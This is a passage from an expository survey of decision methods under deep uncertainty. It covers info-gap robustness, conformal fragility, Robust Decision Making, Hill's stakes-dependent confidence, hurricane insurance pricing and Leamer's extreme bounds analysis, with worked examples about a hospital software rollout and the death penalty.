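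To keep the comparison manageable, the researchers varied only the five inputs most closely related to future emissions and held the rest at their averages. This is a weakness because an input can drive a forecast without affecting the choice, as the winter did in the hospitals' forecast, and an input with little effect on emissions could still change which policy is best. The search for counterexamples partly makes up for this. An algorithm varied the fixed inputs and looked for futures that would overturn the researchers' conclusion. It ran for most of the time they spent writing the paper and found no plausible one. That is good evidence that the conclusion doesn't depend on the model's other inputs, but not that it would hold in models with a different structure, because all 1,611 futures came from the same model.

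### Info-gap theory: how wrong the estimate can be

Info-gap theory, developed by the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim, doesn't need a collection of futures. It starts from the best available estimate and asks how wrong the estimate could be before an option misses the standard. Ben-Haim (2020), in *Lecture Notes on Robustness and Opportuneness*, defines the robustness of an option as

ĥ(q, r) = max { h : min over u in U(h, ũ) of R(q, u) ≥ r },

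where q is the option, ũ the estimate, u the true value, R the payoff and r the lowest acceptable payoff. U(h, ũ) is the set of all values within a distance h of the estimate. The analyst widens this set until its worst payoff falls to the standard, and the distance at that point is the option's robustness.

Ben-Haim's opening example is a beam supported at both ends. If the load may exceed its estimate ũ by up to h, the largest bending moment is (ũ + h) × L² ÷ 8, where L is the length of the beam. The beam fails when this exceeds a critical value M, so its robustness, the largest h it can withstand, is 8M ÷ L² − ũ. Suppose the beam is 4 metres long, the estimated load is 1,000 newtons per metre and M is 3,000 newton-metres. The robustness is then 1,500 − 1,000 = 500 newtons per metre, so the load could be 50 percent higher than estimated. If M were 2,000, the bending moment predicted from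 the estimate, the robustness would be zero. Any option has zero robustness when the standard is its predicted result, because even a tiny error in the wrong direction would make it miss the standard.

In the rollout example, the estimated probability of harm is 0.1, and the probabilities of the other two models stay in the ratio 7 to 2. The table shows how far the probability of harm can rise above 0.1 before each option's average falls below the standard.

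| Lowest acceptable average | Full rollout | Pilot | No rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.53 | No limit |
| 10 | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0 |
| 25 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0 |

Not rolling out is the most robust option if the hospitals only need to avoid an average loss, the pilot is if they need an average of 10, and full rollout is if they need 25. Full rollout becomes more robust than the pilot when the required average rises above about 20, which is what both options average at the switching point of 0.27.

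The theory also includes a measure called opportuneness, which is the smallest error in the estimate that would make a much better result possible. Full rollout would average 70 if the probability of harm were about 0.05 lower than estimated, but the pilot could not average 70 even if harm were impossible.

*A bird's view of info‐gap decision theory*, by the theory's leading critic, Moshe Sniedovich, argues that info-gap is just a simple case of Wald's maximin rule. Ben-Haim (2010) accepts that any info-gap choice can be described afterwards as a maximin choice by picking a suitable range of error. But the person choosing must start with different information under each approach, because maximin on averages needs a largest plausible error and info-gap needs a lowest acceptable result. If the probability of harm could be as high as 0.40, the pilot has the better worst-case average. Hospitals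 that need an average of 25 would still prefer full rollout under info-gap, because it meets that standard over a wider range of error, even though neither option can guarantee it.

Sniedovich's more serious charge is that the theory searches only near the estimate. *Fooled by Local Robustness* (Sniedovich, 2012) identifies the theory's robustness measure with the "radius of stability", which measures how a system copes with disturbances around a known value. *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2011) explains that this is a problem under severe uncertainty because the estimate may be a wild guess, and the theory gives no reason to think the truth is more likely to be near it than far away.

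For example, suppose an unknown quantity is somewhere between 0 and 100, and the estimate is 20. Option A meets the standard only if the quantity is between 10 and 30. Option B meets it unless the quantity is between 25 and 26. A's robustness is 10 and B's is 5, so A ranks higher under info-gap. If the estimate is only a guess, almost anyone would prefer B.

Ben-Haim replies that starting from an estimate doesn't make the theory local, because the range around the estimate keeps widening until the option fails. The larger the error needed to make the option fail, the wider the range over which one can be confident in it. If a small error is enough, that is a warning that one can be confident only near the estimate. Ben-Haim concedes that a different best guess would usually lead to a different decision.

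This reply works for the hospitals but not for options A and B. In the rollout example, both averages fall steadily as harm becomes more likely, and the pilot meets a standard of 10 at every probability of harm where full rollout does, plus some higher ones. The pilot is therefore at least as likely to succeed whatever one believes about the probability of harm, so a bad estimate doesn't matter. Ben-Haim has proved more generally that the more robust option is also the more likely to meet the standard, but only under certain conditions. Options A and B don't satisfy them, since each succeeds in some cases where the other fails. Choosing A then makes sense only if the truth is probably close to the estimate.

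The same review quotes two papers in which the engineer Jim Hall and co-authors added roughly that assumption. In one, they assume that values become less likely the further they are from the estimate. This repairs the argument, but it is a judgement about probability, which info-gap theory was supposed to do without.

Measuring distance is also a problem when more than one quantity is uncertain. The analyst has to choose a common scale to decide, for example, whether an error of 0.1 in the probability of harm is as large as an error of 50 in the loss, and the choice can change the ranking. Another of the *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2011) quotes the philosopher Jan Sprenger's complaint that analysts often make this choice without discussing it.

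### Conformal fragility: a scale from past errors

Zhao, Jiang and Qi (2026), in *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making*, base the scale on the past errors of the person or model making the forecasts. They choose a score that measures how far an outcome was from its forecast, and calculate it for past cases that the forecaster had not learned from. If 90 percent of those scores are below some level, the next score has about a 90 percent chance of being below it too, provided that the new case is like the old ones. This method, called conformal prediction, works even if nobody knows how the forecaster reaches its answers.

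Zhao and colleagues then define the conformal fragility of an option as the smallest number k for which

a(x, d) − τ ≤ k × s(d, d̂) for every possible outcome d,

where a(x, d) is the cost of option x if the outcome is d, τ is the highest acceptable cost, d̂ is the forecast and s is the score. A high k means that a small forecast error can make the option miss its target badly. This is a different use of the word from "fragile recommendation", because k describes one option by itself and doesn't ask whether another would be better.

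Suppose the hospitals forecast that software of this kind does harm in 10 percent of installations, and nine out of ten of their past forecasts of such rates were within 15 percentage points. If the score is the error in the harm rate and the lowest acceptable average is 25, k is 50 for the pilot and about 194 for full rollout. With an error of 0.15, the pilot would therefore fall at most 7.5 below the standard and full rollout at most 29 below it. The pilot is less fragile, although full rollout ranks higher under info-gap with the same standard. The rankings differ because info-gap measures how large an error has to be before an option falls below the standard, whereas k limits how far below it the option can fall for a given error.

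These limits can be very loose. If the harm rate were 0.25, full rollout would miss the standard by only 0.8 and the pilot by 4.2. k is so high for full rollout because the definition includes every possible outcome, even one in which all installations do harm. In this example, the measure is close to the cautious view.

Zhao and colleagues also show that, when the uncertainty affects only costs and some technical conditions hold, setting a target and setting a reliability level lead to the same range of decisions. A manager can then see which cost target 95 percent reliability implies, or which reliability level a given cost target implies. On a standard test problem, their method, which protects against errors up to a calibrated level, improved on two other robust methods by between 23 and 98 percent. It also improved reliability and cut costs in a study of an online grocer's stock control.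 The method is least useful where uncertainty is deepest. A government considering its first carbon tax, for example, has no past forecasts to learn from, while a grocer has thousands.

### Does counting futures bring probabilities back in?

Evidence that these methods lead to better decisions is hard to get because many of the policies will take decades to show results. Mogensen and Thorstad conclude that Robust Decision Making has to be judged on its logic for now, and they raise two challenges to it.

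One way to define "most" is Martin Starr's domain criterion of 1966, which the developers of Robust Decision Making cite as an inspiration. Starr proposed giving equal weight to every possible assignment of probabilities to the models, then choosing the option that has the best average under the largest share of those assignments. With three models, the assignments form a triangle in which each corner stands for certainty about one model. The lines along which two options have equal averages divide the triangle into regions, and each option's share is the fraction of the triangle where it has the best average. The option of no rollout is best in the corner near "does harm", which covers (20 ÷ 60) × (20 ÷ 35), or 19 percent, of the triangle. Full rollout is best on 34 percent and the pilot on 47 percent, so Starr's criterion picks the pilot.

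Starr wanted to avoid relying on a single assignment, but giving equal weight to all assignments looks like a probability of probabilities. Savage had already pointed out that this leads back to a single probability. If someone gives definite weights to different views of how likely harm is, and agrees that they should believe whichever view is correct, their own probability of harm has to be the weighted average of those views. In Starr's triangle, the average for each model is exactly one third, so hospitals that began by saying they could not put a number on harm would end up with one.

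Robust Decision Making can also count the probability assignments on which an option does acceptably well, and Mogensen and Thorstad offer its supporters a reply. Weights are probabilities only if exactly one of the possibilities they apply to is true. When evidence is thin, there may be no single correct assignment, and the whole set may correctly describe what we know. Counting assignments would then be more like counting votes on a committee than assigning them probabilities. Mogensen and Thorstad are not sure how convincing this reply is. Writers on deep uncertainty often call the probabilities "unknown", which suggests that there is a correct assignment that nobody has found.

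The reply fails completely for futures, because only one will happen. Counting the futures in which an option succeeds is therefore hard to distinguish from treating all the futures as equally likely. In 1972, Jonathan Rosenhead and co-authors noted that their own measure of robustness, which counts acceptable outcomes, is equivalent to giving every outcome the same probability and scoring it 1 if acceptable and 0 if not.

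Like equal weighting, counting can put a different option ahead when one model is split into several versions. Sampling evenly from a range doesn't solve this, because the shares depend on the unit of measurement. If the hospitals can install the software at between one and four sites a month, rates of two or more make up two thirds of the range, but only one third when measured in months per site. The problem is even clearer in the carbon study, where the algorithm picked the 1,611 futures for variety, not likelihood.

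Requiring success in every plausible future would avoid counting, but then one far-fetched future could rule out an option, which the good-enough view was meant to prevent. Robalino and Lempert's chart offers a better solution by showing how likely certain conditions would have to be before the choice changed. People then bring in probabilities openly, at the end, and only for the conditions that matter. This answers the objection that probabilities are being smuggled in, but it gives up the idea that counting futures can settle the choice.

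### Why accept good enough when better is available?

The economist Herbert Simon, who introduced the term "satisficing", justified it with cases where waiting for the best option is costly. Someone selling a house, for example, sees offers one at a time, so it makes sense to accept the first one above a set price. The hospitals don't face this problem, because all three options are already in front of them. Mogensen and Thorstad think that Robust Decision Making is closer to the philosopher Michael Slote's version of satisficing, in which a person may knowingly choose less than the best. Slote imagined a dying man in a fairy tale who is given one wish and asks for his family to be comfortably well off, though he could have asked for more.

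Taken literally, this rule could let the hospitals pick an option that is worse than another under every model. If a second version of the pilot gained 5 more under every model, both versions could still meet the standard, and the hospitals could choose either. They can easily avoid this by using the standard to make a shortlist and then dropping any option that another one beats under every model.

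Ben-Haim gives a more positive reason for having a standard. A model's "best" option is best only if the model is right, and someone who has to reach a certain result may care more about reaching it than about how far they exceed it. If the hospitals will lose their funding unless the project at least breaks even, not rolling out is certain to succeed. If they will lose it unless the project makes a gain, not rolling out is certain to fail, and either of the other options is at least as good. Neither conclusion requires probabilities. A defender of expected value can accept this too, by scoring success as 1 and failure as 0. The standard is then part of what the hospitals value rather than a reason to settle for less.

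Mogensen and Thorstad find another defence in voting theory. They treat each assignment of probabilities as a voter. Starr's criterion counts only each voter's top option, so similar options can split the vote. Suppose the hospitals replace the pilot with two almost identical pilots, one urban and one rural, and each is slightly better on half of the assignments that favoured the original pilot. Each gets about 23 percent of the vote, and full rollout wins with 34 percent. It seems absurd that offering a second pilot should lead to full rollout.

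In approval voting, each voter backs every option it finds acceptable, so the two pilots don't take votes from each other. The table shows the share of all assignments on which each option's average reaches a fixed standard.

| Lowest acceptable average | Full rollout | Pilot | No rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47% | 81% | 100% |
| 10 | 40% | 57% | 0% |
| 20 | 32% | 27% | 0% |

Splitting the pilot in two would leave the other columns unchanged. But the defence works only if the standard is fixed, and Robust Decision Making often uses regret, which depends on the other options on the list. Adding the previous section's reckless rollout with dismissals raises the pilot's largest regret from 60 to 160, and then no option has a regret of at most 60 under every model. Mogensen and Thorstad therefore prefer a fixed standard. Lempert and colleagues defend regret, arguing that decision makers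 want to avoid choices that will later look foolish beside the alternatives.

The table also shows that the result depends heavily on the fixed standard, since each row has a different winner. Mogensen and Thorstad admit that approval voting may be better than backing a single favourite without being the best method, and that other methods need no standard. The pilot has a higher average than full rollout on 66 percent of all assignments and a higher average than no rollout on 81 percent. It would therefore win a straight vote against either, and adding a second, nearly identical pilot would not make full rollout win. If the hospitals only want to prevent vote-splitting, they don't need a good-enough standard.

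A fixed standard is easier to defend when missing it would be a disaster in itself. Mogensen and Thorstad give the example of a runaway greenhouse effect that makes the Earth uninhabitable. If no policy could have prevented it, every policy would have zero regret, but the outcome would still be a catastrophe.

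## The stakes view: require more models to agree when more is at stake

The voting methods in the previous section count how many probability assignments favour an option. The stakes view requires every assignment within a range to favour it, and that range gets wider as the decision gets more important.

### Three rules for a set of probabilities

The philosophers Isaac Levi and James Joyce and the statistician Peter Walley held that when evidence is thin, we should use a set of probability assignments instead of a single one. Hill (2019), in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making*, compares such a set to a committee in which each member has one assignment. The committee accepts a claim, such as "harm is less likely than not", only if the claim is true on every member's assignment.

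A set of probabilities doesn't tell anyone what to choose until it is combined with a rule. There are three main ones:

- Levi's rule permits an option if at least one member ranks it first.
- Walley's rule, maximality, permits an option unless some single rival has a higher average on every member's assignment.
- The unanimity rule recommends an option only if every member ranks it first.

Levi's and Walley's rules differ if the hospitals can also install the software in half of their sites, for half the payoffs of full rollout. No member would rank this half rollout first, because full rollout is better when its average payoff is positive and no rollout is better when that average is negative. But half rollout beats the pilot if the probability of harm is below about 0.11, and it beats full rollout if the probability is above 0.35. No single rival is better throughout the range from 0.05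 to 0.40, so Walley's rule permits half rollout and Levi's does not.

| Rule | Harm between 0.05 and 0.15 | Between 0.05 and 0.40 | Between 0.05 and 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some member ranks it first | Full rollout | Full rollout, pilot | Full rollout, pilot, no rollout |
| No rival beats it on every member | Full rollout | Full rollout, pilot, half rollout | All four |
| Every member ranks it first | Full rollout | None | None |

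The rules give the same answer when the members agree. If they disagree, the first two rules permit more options as the range widens, and the third recommends nothing.

Permissive rules can also let the hospitals pass up a guaranteed gain. Suppose the probability of harm could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.8, and someone offers the hospitals two bets, one after the other. The first wins 15 if the software is harmless and loses 10 if it does harm. The second wins 15 if it does harm and loses 10 if it is harmless. Taking both guarantees a gain of 5. But some members would refuse the first bet and others would refuse the second, so Levi's and Walley's rules allow the hospitals to refuse both. In *Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, the philosopher Adam Elga argues that no rule for choosing with a set of probabilities is acceptable, so rational people should have precise probabilities.

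### Widening the set as the stakes rise

The outcome of any of these rules depends heavily on how wide the set is. Bradley (2025), in *Catastrophe insurance decision making when the science is uncertain*, argues that most current theories only partly help insurers because they take the size of the set as given, when choosing it is part of making a reasonable decision.

Brian Hill, a decision theorist at the business school HEC Paris, proposes that the stakes should determine how many models must agree. In *Confidence and decision* (2013), he imagines a regional governor deciding whether to allow a factory whose fumes might damage nearby maize. The experts disagree somewhat about how likely the damage is, but "at most 1 in 100,000" fairly summarises their views, and the governor approves the factory. The project falls through, and the next proposal is to grow genetically modified maize on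 the same land. Its pollen is exactly as likely to reach the neighbouring farms as the fumes were, but the possible gains and losses are a thousand times larger. The governor is no longer comfortable relying on the same estimate.

Hill gives a similar example with numbers. An urn holds a million balls, each red or blue. The governor knows for certain that at most 10,000 are red, and advisers estimate that at most ten are. A small bet wins $10,000 on blue and loses $1 million on red. A governor who trusts the advisers will value it at $9,989.90 or more. A large bet wins $10 million on blue and loses $1 billion on red. A governor who relies only on what is certain will refuse it, because it could lose $100,000 on average. If money measures value directly, neither expected value nor maxmin expected utility with a fixed set can justify taking the small bet and refusing the large one, because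 multiplying every payoff by a thousand doesn't change what they recommend.

Hill's approach has two parts. The first is a series of sets of probabilities, each inside the next. People are more confident in claims that hold throughout a wider set, but fewer claims do. The sets are like a small circle of leading scientists inside a larger circle of professors, which is itself inside a circle of all active researchers. A claim that only the leading scientists agree on deserves less confidence than one that all the researchers accept.

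The second part is a function D that assigns a set to each level of stakes s. As s rises, D(s) can grow but never shrink. With the unanimity rule, option a is better than option b if

E_P[u(a, m)] > E_P[u(b, m)] for every P in D(s).

Other rules can also use D(s). For example, one can compare options by their lowest averages within D(s), which is maxmin expected utility with a set that depends on the stakes.

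In the rollout example, suppose experts are fairly confident that the probability of harm is between 0.05 and 0.15, but highly confident only that it is between 0.05 and 0.40. If the software books meeting rooms, a harmful rollout wastes staff time, and the hospital board may settle for fair confidence. Full rollout then beats the pilot at every probability in the narrower range, by 39 units at 0.05 and 21 at 0.15. If the software schedules operations, the units in the same table might stand for injured patients, and the board may insist on high confidence, which requires the wider range. At 0.40 the pilot leads by 23, so full rollout is no longer better at every probability considered, and the same evidence doesn't support it.

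To apply this, the board only has to ask how confident the experts are that the probability of harm is below the switching point of 0.27, and whether that confidence is high enough for the decision. It doesn't need every set in the series.

Defenders of expected value can object that the payoffs and the utility scale already account for the stakes, but neither depends on how good the evidence is. Suppose again that one estimate of 0.1 comes from ten installations and another from a thousand. Hill suggests using statistical confidence intervals as the nested sets, with higher confidence levels for more important decisions. For one harmful installation in ten, a 50 percent interval runs from about 0.03 to 0.25, entirely below the switching point, but a 95 percent interval extends past it to 0.45. For 100 in 1,000, even a 99 percent interval runs only from about 0.08 to 0.13. The larger sample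 therefore supports full rollout whether the stakes are high or low, while the smaller one supports it only when they are low. People who think this difference in evidence should affect today's choice have a reason to prefer Hill's approach over averaging.

The approach also divides the work between experts, who say how confident they are in each range, and policy makers, who decide how much confidence a decision requires. With a single fixed set, these two judgments are hard to separate, because a wide set could reflect either poor evidence or a cautious analyst. Including every probability that the evidence doesn't strictly rule out wouldn't solve this. Hill notes that even a million draws from an urn, half of them black, strictly rule out only the probabilities 0 and 1 for black.

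Hill shows that someone whose odds vary with the stakes need not accept a series of bets that is certain to lose. The usual argument that they would assumes that a person has one price at which they would buy or sell a bet, and that they offer the same odds on $1 as on $1 million. Suppose an urn of 100 balls contains at least 10 black and at least 20 white ones. A person might pay up to $100,000 for a bet that wins $1 million on black, and sell it for no less than $800,000. For a $1 bet, they might pay much more than 10 cents. Neither the gap between their buying and selling prices nor the change in their odds leads to a certain loss. Hill's approach does share the problem described in earlier sections, that people may abandon their plans when new information arrives. Hill answers that the failures of expected value under severe uncertainty matter more.

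### Hurricane insurance

*Making confident decisions with model ensembles* (Roussos, Bradley and Frigg, 2021) applies the approach to hurricane insurance. Insurers usually buy their forecasts from specialist firms, which often combine many models. One leading firm, Risk Management Solutions, averages the forecasts of 13 models. In some of these models, the quiet hurricane seasons of the 1970s and 1980s are part of a recurring natural cycle, while in others they resulted mainly from volcanic particles that cooled the sea.

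There is little evidence for choosing between such models. The standard US database has about 300 storms, a third of them major, and at most 120 years of usable records. Yet the British regulator requires insurers to plan so that they fail no more than once in 200 years. When modellers average the models, the weights also depend on which of many scoring methods they use. Roussos and colleagues report that some insurers distrust the averages and multiply them by a safety factor, which they have no principled way to choose.

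In their simplified example, an insurer sells one policy, which pays $100,000 if a hurricane hits Fort Lauderdale in 2021. The insurer has to hold $100,000 in reserve, which costs 5 percent a year, so the lowest profitable price is $5,000 plus the expected payout. Ten invented models give hurricane probabilities between 0.0061 and 0.0092. The researchers start with the best-scoring model, which gives 0.0070, and add the others in order of their scores, which widens the range. They then group the ranges into three levels of confidence and use the narrowest range at each level. Because one model was built for another region, they arrange the groups so that no decision depends on it.

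The insurer's entire business is at risk but nobody's life is, so they rate the stakes at 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. The insurer they imagine requires medium confidence for stakes between 0.6 and 0.9, so it bases the price on the highest probability in the medium range. Their figures also give the prices at the other two confidence levels.

| Method | Probabilities considered | Probability used | Lowest price |
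|---|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | 0.0070 | 0.0070 | $5,700 |
| Weighted average | Average of all ten | 0.0072 | $5,720 |
| Medium confidence | 0.0068 to 0.0076 | 0.0076 | $5,760 |
| High confidence | 0.0061 to 0.0091 | 0.0091 | $5,910 |
| Average, doubled for safety | None beyond the average | 0.0144 | $6,440 |

The medium-confidence price is 0.7 percent above the average-based price and 10.5 percent below the doubled one. If the insurer sells 20 such policies and spreads the cost of the same reserve over them, the three prices are $1,010, $970 and $1,690. (This assumes that 20 policies need no more reserve than one, which would be wrong if a single hurricane could trigger them all.)

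Roussos and colleagues conclude that doubling the average is baseless and loses insurers business. The first criticism is fair, but the second depends on trusting the models. The doubled probability of 0.0144 is higher than any of the ten predictions, but it is excessive only if the true probability lies within their range. The example shows that an insurer can apply the method and explain the resulting price, but showing that the price is better would require comparing it with actual losses.

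Choosing the order in which to add models to the range also takes judgement. If nobody can say which models are better, Roussos and colleagues suggest adding them in order of how close their predictions are to a central one, but they admit that closeness may have nothing to do with quality. In the worst case, the models share so many flaws that even their full range deserves only low confidence. A high-stakes decision then requires a range wider than any model supports, which in the extreme runs from 0 to 1. At that point the approach gives almost no guidance, though it does show that the models cannot justify the decision.

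### Confidence levels in climate reports

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change already publishes claims in roughly the form that Hill's approach requires. *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Policy Making* (Hill 2025) quotes the panel's 2021 findings on climate sensitivity, the eventual warming if carbon dioxide in the air doubles. The panel's best estimate is 3°C. It has high confidence that the value is "likely" between 2.5 and 4°C and "virtually certain" to be above 1.5°C, but only medium confidence that it is "very likely" below 5°C.

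"Likely" means a probability of at least 66 percent and "very likely" at least 90 percent. A planner who needs only medium confidence can therefore assume that the chance of exceeding 5°C is at most 10 percent. A planner who needs high confidence can't use that claim, and the remaining claims allow up to a 34 percent chance of warming outside the range from 2.5 to 4°C, all of which could be above 5°C. Someone designing a sea wall to protect a city should then check that the design is still the best choice if the chance of extreme warming is 34 percent. For a car park, it might be enough to check the design at 10 percent.

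The panel sometimes allows for flaws in the models by lowering the probability it reports, as when it calls a range that covers 90 percent of model results "likely". Roussos and colleagues would prefer it to call the same range "very likely" with medium confidence and "likely" with high confidence. On the stakes view, that would be more useful because planners could pick the claim that suits their decision.

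### Who measures the stakes

Hill leaves the measure of stakes open. It could be an option's worst outcome, the gap between its best and worst outcomes, or the chance of falling below some threshold. If the hospitals use the worst outcome, the stakes are 150 for full rollout, 20 for the pilot and 0 for no rollout, which treats inaction as safe. If they use the largest regret instead, the stakes are 150, 60 and 100, so inaction no longer counts as safe.

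Stakes can be assigned to each option or to the choice as a whole. Hill (2016), in *Incomplete preferences and confidence*, gives an example in which assigning them to the whole choice produces circular preferences. There are two possible states, and the best estimate of the first state's probability is 0.6. Option F pays 500 in either state. G pays 4,100 in the first and loses 2,000 in the second. H pays 1,000 in the first and nothing in the second. Any choice that includes G could lose 2,000, so the person considers probabilities from 0.4 to 0.8 and compares each option's lowest average payoff. These are 500 for F, 440 for G and 400 for H, so the person prefers F to G and G to H. But a choice between F and H cannot lead to a loss, so the person uses only 0.6 and prefers H to F, by 600 to 500. If each option has its own stakes instead, H scores 600, F 500 and G 440, and the preferences are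 no longer circular.

Even with a sensible measure, whoever rates the stakes may be able to decide the result. In the hurricane example, a rating of 0.95 instead of 0.75 would have raised the price to $5,910. A manager who wants the software could likewise describe the stakes as modest. The best protection is to fix the scale before anyone knows which option it will favour. Roussos and colleagues treat the insurer's attitude to stakes as a stable policy for all its decisions. A hospital board could rule in advance that any project that might injure patients requires high confidence. People could still argue about whether the rule covers a particular project, but they could no longer adjust the standard to suit that project.

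### Small decisions that add up

Suppose ten hospitals decide about the software one at a time, and each would bear a tenth of the gains and losses. Each hospital could lose at most 15, so it judges the decision by the narrow range and installs the software. Together, the hospitals have carried out a full rollout, with a possible loss of 150, on evidence that the board would have found too weak if it had decided for all ten at once.

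Hill discusses a similar case, in which a person might be willing to add a $10 bet on an uncertain event to whatever they already own. Ordinarily, it would follow that they should also be willing to place 1,000 such bets at once, for $10,000. Hill rejects this inference and allows the person to have no settled preference about the large bet. That makes the person's attitudes consistent, but it doesn't help someone who accepts the small bets one after another and ends up with all 1,000.

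A better reply is to count existing commitments. Hill's framework lets the stakes depend on the context, so the stakes of the tenth hospital's decision can include the losses that the first nine already risk. This makes sense when the decisions depend on the same uncertain fact. If the software is harmful, it will probably cause losses in all ten hospitals together. The same reasoning doesn't apply to ten unrelated programs with separate risks, because they are very unlikely to all fail. An organisation that added up the worst losses from everything it does would find the stakes too high to do anything. So the reply works only if somebody keeps track of which decisions share a risk, which is easy to neglect when different managers make them.

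### When no option is favoured throughout

When the set covers probabilities of harm from 0.05 to 0.40, no option is best on every member. But the pilot beats no rollout on all of them, so unanimity can rule out an option even when it can't identify the best one.

The economist Truman Bewley suggested keeping the status quo unless an alternative is better under every plausible model. Hospitals without the software would run a pilot and stop there, because full rollout isn't better than the pilot under every model. Hospitals that had already installed it everywhere would keep it, because the pilot isn't better than full rollout under every model either. The same evidence would justify different policies depending only on where each group started. That may be reasonable if switching is expensive, but the payoffs should then include that cost.

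Another possibility is to put off the choice. In Hill's *Deferral, incomplete preferences and confidence*, a person defers exactly when their confidence is too low for the stakes. An organisation might use the time to consult a reviewer. But for the hospitals, deferring means no rollout for now, which the members agree is worse than a pilot.

Hill describes two strategies for people who have to choose. The first is to respect confidence, using only the claims held with enough confidence for the stakes and adding a cautious rule to break the deadlock. If that rule is maxmin expected utility, they choose the pilot, as on the cautious view. The second is to go on hunches, using the narrowest set however little confidence they have in it, and this leads them to choose full rollout. If the narrowest set contains a single probability, the second strategy is the same as maximising expected value.

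Hill associates hunches with entrepreneurs and with generals in battle, and the more careful strategy with doctors and with officials who license nuclear plants. If a board demands high confidence because patients could be hurt, but follows a hunch when it lacks that confidence, it abandons its standard in the cases the standard was meant for. The careful strategy is therefore more consistent for the operating theatres. But it needs a cautious rule to reach a decision, so anyone who rejects such rules will reject the strategy too.

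## How far the verdict "robust" depends on the analyst's choices

A hospital board that follows the careful strategy still has to decide which models to consider. All four views leave choices like this open, and they can change the verdict. Full rollout, for example, is fragile only because the analysts' list of models includes "does harm". If the options and payoffs stay the same, adding a model can make a robust recommendation fragile but never the reverse, because an option's largest regret can't shrink when the list of models grows. An analyst can therefore strengthen the case against the software by adding models, or the case for it by removing them.

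### Extreme bounds and the death penalty

In *Sensitivity Analyses Would Help* (1985), Leamer, who introduced the term "fragile", calls a conclusion sturdy only if the range of assumptions is wide enough to be credible and the resulting range of conclusions is narrow enough to be useful. An analyst who leaves out every awkward model has too narrow a range of assumptions to meet this standard, and including every conceivable model will usually produce too wide a range of conclusions.

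Extreme bounds analysis applies this standard to regression, which estimates how one quantity changes with another while holding other things constant.

1. The analyst picks the variable of interest, such as executions.
2. The analyst sorts the other variables into those that every model must include and those that are doubtful.
3. The analyst estimates the effect in every model that has the required variables and any combination of the doubtful ones, including weighted sums such as unemployment plus twice the share of young people.
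4. The analyst reports the lowest and highest estimates. If they have opposite signs, the conclusion is fragile.

In a 1983 paper, Leamer applied the method to the question of whether the death penalty deters murder. The economist Isaac Ehrlich had estimated in 1975, from national US figures for 1933 to 1969, that each execution prevented seven or eight murders. Other economists found that the effect disappeared when they left out the years after 1962. Leamer used figures for 44 states in 1950. When he included every variable, an extra execution was associated with about 13 fewer murders, with a standard error (the usual measure of chance variation) of about 7. He then imagined five researchers who disagreed about which variables were doubtful.

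| Researcher | Doubtful variables | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-winger | All except punishment | −22.6 | −0.9 |
| Rational maximiser | Social conditions | −15.9 | −10.2 |
| Eye for an eye | All except the chance of execution | −28.7 | 1.9 |
| Bleeding heart | All except economic conditions | −25.6 | 12.4 |
| Crime of passion | Punishment | −17.3 | 4.1 |

Each estimate is the change in the number of murders for each extra execution. The right-winger and the rational maximiser would conclude that executions deter murder, and the other three could not tell whether they do. Leamer concluded that any inference about deterrence from these data was "too fragile to be believed".

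The analyst doesn't have to run every possible regression. Two are enough, one with all the doubtful variables and one with none of them. The midpoint of the bounds is the average of the two estimates, and the distance from the midpoint to either bound is

½ × √(χ² × (V_with − V_without)),

where V_with and V_without are the squared standard errors of the two estimates (calculated with the same figure for random noise), and χ² measures how much worse the model fits when it has none of the doubtful variables. Suppose the estimates are −13 and −10, with standard errors of 7 and 5. If χ² is 16, the bounds are −21.3 and −1.7, and the sign is safe. If χ² is 36, they are −26.2 and 3.2. So the more the doubtful variables help to explain the murder rate, the wider the bounds become.

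The main objection, made by Michael McAleer, Adrian Pagan and Paul Volker in *What Will Take the Con Out of Econometrics?* (1985), is that the extreme estimates can come from models that the data reject. This can happen because the bounds include zero only if leaving out all the doubtful variables worsens the fit at least as much as leaving out the variable of interest. With nine doubtful variables, for example, a χ² of 36 would occur less than once in 10,000 times if none of them mattered, so a model without them is hardly plausible. McAleer and colleagues also complained that the result depends on how the researcher sorts the variables, as Leamer's table shows. Leamer had already given a partial answer in *Sets of Posterior Means with Bounded Variance Priors* (1982), which provides narrower bounds for researchers who can say roughly how large the doubtful effects might be.

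Ehrlich returned to the dispute with Zhiqiang Liu in *Sensitivity Analyses of the Deterrence Hypothesis* (1999). They applied extreme bounds analysis to standard models of demand, production and investment in education, and argued that by its standard, basic economic laws would count as fragile. Suppose, for example, that shops charge more for umbrellas on rainy days and still sell more of them. If the analyst treats rainfall as a doubtful variable, at least one model will leave it out, and in that model higher prices will seem to make people buy more umbrellas. Ehrlich and Liu concluded that economic theory should decide which variables a model must include. Their own analysis followed this principle and supported deterrence.

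The umbrella case is a good argument for requiring rainfall in the model, since nobody disputes why it belongs there. Theory is much less help in deciding what belongs in a model of murder, because people disagree about whether murderers weigh the risk of punishment at all, and a model built on the theory that they do assumes part of what it is meant to test. In 2012, a US National Research Council committee that included Manski reviewed the research since the 1970s and concluded that the studies gave no useful information on whether the death penalty raises the murder rate, lowers it or leaves it unchanged. Leamer's verdict on this question has held up well, even though the method can also classify sound conclusions as fragile.

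A less strict standard can reverse the verdict. In *A Sensitivity Analysis of Cross-Country Growth Regressions* (1992), Ross Levine and David Renelt used extreme bounds to test the proposed causes of economic growth and found almost all of them fragile. Xavier Sala-i-Martin thought this test too strict, because a proposed cause can fail on a single odd regression among thousands. *I Just Ran Two Million Regressions* (1997) accepts a cause if about 95 percent of the distribution of its estimates lies on one side of zero. By this standard, 22 of the 59 candidates passed.

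### Which futures to simulate

Analysts who have settled on a model still have to choose which values of its uncertain inputs to try. Many tests of this choice use the Lake Problem, an invented case in which a town decides how much phosphorus to release into a lake each year for 100 years. Next year's pollution is

X_(t+1) = X_t + a_t + Y_t + X_t^q ÷ (1 + X_t^q) − b × X_t,

where X_t is this year's pollution, a_t is what the town releases and Y_t is the natural inflow. The fraction is the pollution that returns from the sediment, and b × X_t is the amount that the lake removes. With the commonly used values b = 0.42 and q = 2, a lake that receives no more pollution will clean itself if X is below about 0.54. Above that level, pollution returns from the sediment faster than the lake can remove it, and X climbs to about 1.84 with no further help from the town. Releasing more phosphorus earns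 the town money until the lake crosses the threshold.

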